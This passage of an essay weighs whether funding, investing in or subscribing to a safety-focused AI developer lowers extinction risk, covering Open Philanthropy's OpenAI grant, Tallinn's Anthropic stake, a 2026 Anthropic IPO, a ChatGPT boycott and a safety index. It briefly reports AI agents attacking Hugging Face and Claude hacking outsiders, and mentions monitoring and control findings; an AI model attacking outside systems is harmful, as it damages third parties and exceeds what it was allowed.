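Support can also change what companies expect to be rewarded for, and this effect might be larger. Suppose the careful company has a 25% chance of coming first, and its rivals see customers reward it for delaying a dangerous model. If the rivals copy the delay and their own risk falls from 30% to 29%, total risk falls by 0.75 points, five times as much as from the one-point shift. But the rivals have to know what the customers are paying for. Buying from a company because of its general reputation for safety gives no company a reason to delay a dangerous model.

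### A donor who paid for influence

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended granting $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy (2017) justified the grant more by this partnership than by what the money would pay for. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two companies or nonprofits most likely to matter. It expected that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

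Open Philanthropy hoped to make an important developer more careful, which didn't require OpenAI to come first or to be safer than DeepMind. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research and serious analysis of policy. In return, OpenAI got money it could spend as it liked, and most of its work at the time was on making AI more capable. OpenAI's other large sources of income reassured Open Philanthropy because they made the grant less likely to speed up AI, but they also meant that OpenAI could manage without the grant.

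Open Philanthropy judged OpenAI's leaders to be "highly value-aligned" with it. It knew the company unusually well, because two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked there. They also lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, but such ties make it hard to judge a company impartially. Amodei left in 2020, the year the grant was due to end, because he no longer thought OpenAI was on a path to develop AI safely. Even a donor this close to a company couldn't be sure its judgement would hold for more than a few years.

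Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant after three years by asking whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one. These were the right questions, but people who later looked for a published review couldn't find one. Karnofsky has said the board seat let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early stage, and acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world. One critic called AI capabilities probably the most dangerous thing a donor could fund. Another thought $30 million was a lot to pay for a board seat.

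The critics have the stronger case on speed, given how ChatGPT later hurried Google. But $30 million was small compared with what Microsoft and others later invested, so OpenAI might have done much the same without it. The benefit is just as hard to establish, because nobody has published a list of decisions OpenAI would have made differently without Karnofsky on the board.

### An investor's doubts

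Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune from Skype, was an early investor in DeepMind and led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care" but had mixed feelings about Anthropic from the start. He thought it was great to have a company focused on safety, but called its creation "proliferation" because another competitor might speed up development.

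Investing in place of another investor is like taking a job that somebody else would otherwise fill. If another investor would have provided the same $124 million, Tallinn's money didn't speed up the race or put Anthropic ahead. It could do good only if he used his stake differently from the investor he displaced. He didn't take a board seat, but he argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who he felt would represent his worries. He also has a policy of spending the profits from his AI investments on AI safety.

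In 2023 Tallinn told Semafor that "Plan A failed". He was disappointed that Anthropic and other companies he had funded hadn't signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. He still thought Anthropic was far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, but he wasn't sure that Anthropic or anyone else should be building such dangerous models. He wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train them.

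He has since defended the investment by saying that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money and that venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic without him. It wasn't clear to him that the world would be better if he had refused. He accepted that the criticism is fair if it applies to a policy for all investors like him rather than to his own decision. He also thought it plausible, though unclear, that having investors who cared about safety helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. If it did, his money wasn't fully replaceable. Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for his work on decision theory, turned down a chance to invest because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or become biased in its favour.

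Tallinn's shares are worth most if AI advances quickly, which is also when he thinks his donations will be needed most. But shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly, and he has admitted that his policy doesn't work well if dangerous AI arrives very soon.

### The Anthropic share offering

Anthropic went public on 18 November 2026, selling 956 million shares at $83 each. Its founders sold over 23 million of their own. Anthropic also arranged a $26 billion private sale to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which brought the total to more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

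One buyer could hardly affect how much Anthropic raised in its IPO. Investors wanted several times as many shares as were on offer (*Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering*, 2026), so any shares one person refused would have gone to somebody else. People who have bought shares since then have paid the previous owners, not Anthropic. They help the company only by supporting its share price, which makes it easier to raise more money and to pay staff in shares.

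Together, though, the buyers gave Anthropic about $105 billion. It had already reported almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* reports that it plans to spend the new money on computing power, infrastructure and staff, among other things. The Korea Times' *Anthropic files for potentially biggest IPO ever despite CEO's AI risk warning* (2026) points out that Anthropic filed for the offering, which could speed up its expansion, only weeks after Amodei called for slower development.

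According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), two people told Reuters that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, was hurrying to secure investors before Anthropic's listing. OpenAI would have needed money anyway, but this is some evidence that funding one developer makes others raise money faster.

Buying shares in Anthropic gives a new investor little power to hold it to its mission. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance shareholders' interests with the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). But International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* explains that the founders control 50.1% of the vote on most matters and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. This protects the mission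 from shareholders who want only profit, but it also stops worried shareholders from enforcing it. Investors also disagree on what to enforce. Fortune (2026) spoke to six of them during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models and found them divided.

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors in a filing that it couldn't guarantee its safeguards would be adequate, that rivals might not adopt similar ones, and that the damage from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure. Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic didn't say how likely any of these risks was. The filing is more useful as evidence about how fast Anthropic will move. thezvi interprets it to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will pace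 its work only if the whole industry does. Its six-week delay, announced less than two weeks after the offering, was a partial exception.

Some of the money will also go to competitors. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX, which owns xAI, about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of it is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is 46% of Anthropic's monthly revenue at its October rate of $81 billion a year. A customer who chooses Claude over xAI's Grok for safety reasons therefore helps pay xAI's owner. The deal may not help xAI catch up, since it can't train Grok on chips that Anthropic is renting, but it does give SpaceX money to buy more chips.

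### Customers who left ChatGPT

Customers had their clearest chance to reward one developer over another in February 2026. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI then agreed to put its own models on a classified military network. A boycott campaign called QuitGPT urged people to stop using ChatGPT.

On 28 February, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app 295% more often than the day before (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). American downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13% that day, while Claude's rose by 51% after a 37% rise the day before (Tech Newsday, 2026, *QuitGPT*). Claude overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*).

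Some of the effect lasted at least a month. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) estimates that Claude's share of daily users among the seven leading chatbot apps rose from about 4% in February to 10% in March. ChatGPT's share fell to 38.7%, from almost 52% six months earlier. March was its fourth monthly fall in a row, so the boycott can't explain the whole decline. The figures cover only mobile apps, while much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses that use Claude for software and office work. By October, OpenAI was telling investors that its growth had accelerated.

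The boycott shows that customers can quickly reward a company for a costly decision. But they rewarded its position on surveillance and weapons, not any effort to lower the risk of extinction. Four days before the surge in deletions, Anthropic had replaced its promise to pause with the weaker conditions of its current safety policy. If companies learned anything from that week, it was probably that customers care about military contracts and that weakening a promise to pause does a company little harm.

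A single customer's effect is tiny but not necessarily zero. Suppose 10% more revenue, or $8.1 billion a year, would raise Anthropic's chance of coming first by one percentage point and lower a 30% rival's chance by the same amount. A $240 annual subscription would then prevent about a third of an expected death, ignoring any effect on how soon dangerous AI arrives. But if the same $8.1 billion brought dangerous AI forward by six days, the subscription would cause about a third of an expected death. Nobody knows which of these assumptions is closer to the truth.

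### Evidence that one company is safer

The best-known safety ranking is the AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts, including David Krueger and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

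The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranks Anthropic first in five of six areas, including governance and transparency. Tallinn co-founded the institute, but the experts assign the grades independently. They also criticised Anthropic and recommended that it restore its commitments to pause. No company got more than a C− for existential safety, the area most relevant to extinction risk.

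The index measures how well a company's policies, research and disclosures meet the experts' standards. This helps distinguish a company with a safety team from one without, but nobody knows how much a better grade lowers the chance of extinction. On the index's four-point scale, Anthropic scored 2.66 and OpenAI 2.28, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. That 0.38 difference could correspond to a difference in risk of 15 percentage points, one point, or none if the companies' methods share a fatal flaw. The index also uses evidence only up to 3 June, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before Anthropic disclosed its own incidents.

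The ranking also suggests that the relevant gap in safety may be small. According to Zvi, in mid-November the best models from OpenAI and Google were three and four points behind Anthropic's on Artificial Analysis's index of capability. The three most capable companies were therefore also the top three for safety. If Anthropic's probability of winning the race rises by a point now, most of that point probably comes from OpenAI and Google, not from a company that failed on safety.

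METR and the UK AI Security Institute examine particular models and safeguards more closely. METR's findings on OpenAI's monitoring were about control and its estimate for Anthropic was about speed, so we can't use them to rank the two companies. According to Zvi, METR questioned the methods behind Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low. That is reassuring about the systems in the report, but not about a future superintelligence. The UK institute tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking and checks how well their safeguards hold up. A company can look worse on a test of abilities just because its model is more capable.

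Anthropic's conduct is another kind of evidence. In October, Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed nine things that he thought fitted badly with the company's stated concerns. Several were about speed, such as deals for $500 billion in computing power and heavy spending on using AI to accelerate its own research. Others were about candour and commitment: Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, and it had told Congress in a letter, which it later walked back, that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a configuration error.

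Amodei replied with his own list of decisions that had cost the company money. Anthropic had kept its Mythos models from general release from February to June while it built stronger safeguards against hacking, and he thought this had probably lost it much of a lead of several months. Its filters against biological weapons also block so much legitimate work that competitors advertise their looser ones. It had also helped to pass SB 53, a California AI safety law, after arguing for a stronger version. He called the spending on computing power and research ordinary business, defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility, and agreed that Anthropic could have handled some other matters better, including the letter.

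Zvi thinks Anthropic gave up a lot by making these decisions, though he suspects that other considerations left it little choice in several cases. The decisions are better evidence of care than any published policy, because a company that cared only about winning would have avoided most of them. But the delay and the filters mainly protect against people misusing a model, so they are weaker evidence about whether Anthropic could control a superintelligence.

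Both men could be right, because Calvin's list is partly about added speed and Amodei's is mostly about the risk gap. Amodei connects the two by arguing that a company has much more influence on its rivals' safety if it is at the frontier. A supporter who accepts this still has to weigh that influence against the risk from added speed. If the true risk gap is one percentage point instead of 15, raising the company's chance of winning by one percentage point lowers total risk by only 0.01 points, and by Tan's formula, speeding up the race by about five hours would cancel that reduction.

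### Paying for work outside the companies

Someone who can't tell how large the gap is can fund outside research instead of a developer. Suppose this research cuts every company's risk by a hundredth, from 30% to 29.7% for the rivals and from 15% to 14.85% for the careful company. If the careful company has a 25% chance of coming first, total risk falls from 26.25% to 25.99%. That reduction of 0.26 points is larger than the 0.15 points from helping the careful company win, and the donor doesn't need to know which company is careful.

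Policy work can be compared in the same way. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving with a global pause and a 73.75% chance without one, raising the chance of a pause by one percentage point lowers total risk by about 0.16 percentage points. The benefit is almost the same as that of the one-point shift between companies, but policy work adds no speed that would offset it.

The choice then depends on what each improvement costs, and outside work has an advantage here. A gift of $30 million would be about 0.03% of what Anthropic raised in November. It would be eight times the three-year grant that Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) describes, which went to a small nonprofit that studies alignment. It would be 15 times the grant of nearly $2 million in Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), for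 the Oxford institute where Armstrong and colleagues built their model of a race. A donor could therefore pay for most of such an organisation's work with a sum that would go unnoticed among Anthropic's shareholders.

Outside work has its own problems. Some safety research needs frontier models, some speeds up the race, and the results help only if developers use them. Policy campaigns can fail completely, and Washington's response to the events of 2026 wasn't encouraging. Open Philanthropy's best argument for funding OpenAI was that people inside an important developer can influence decisions that outsiders only learn about. But in 2017 a donor could get a board seat for $30 million, while in November 2026 Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the other buyers in the private sale paid Anthropic $26 billion for nonvoting shares.
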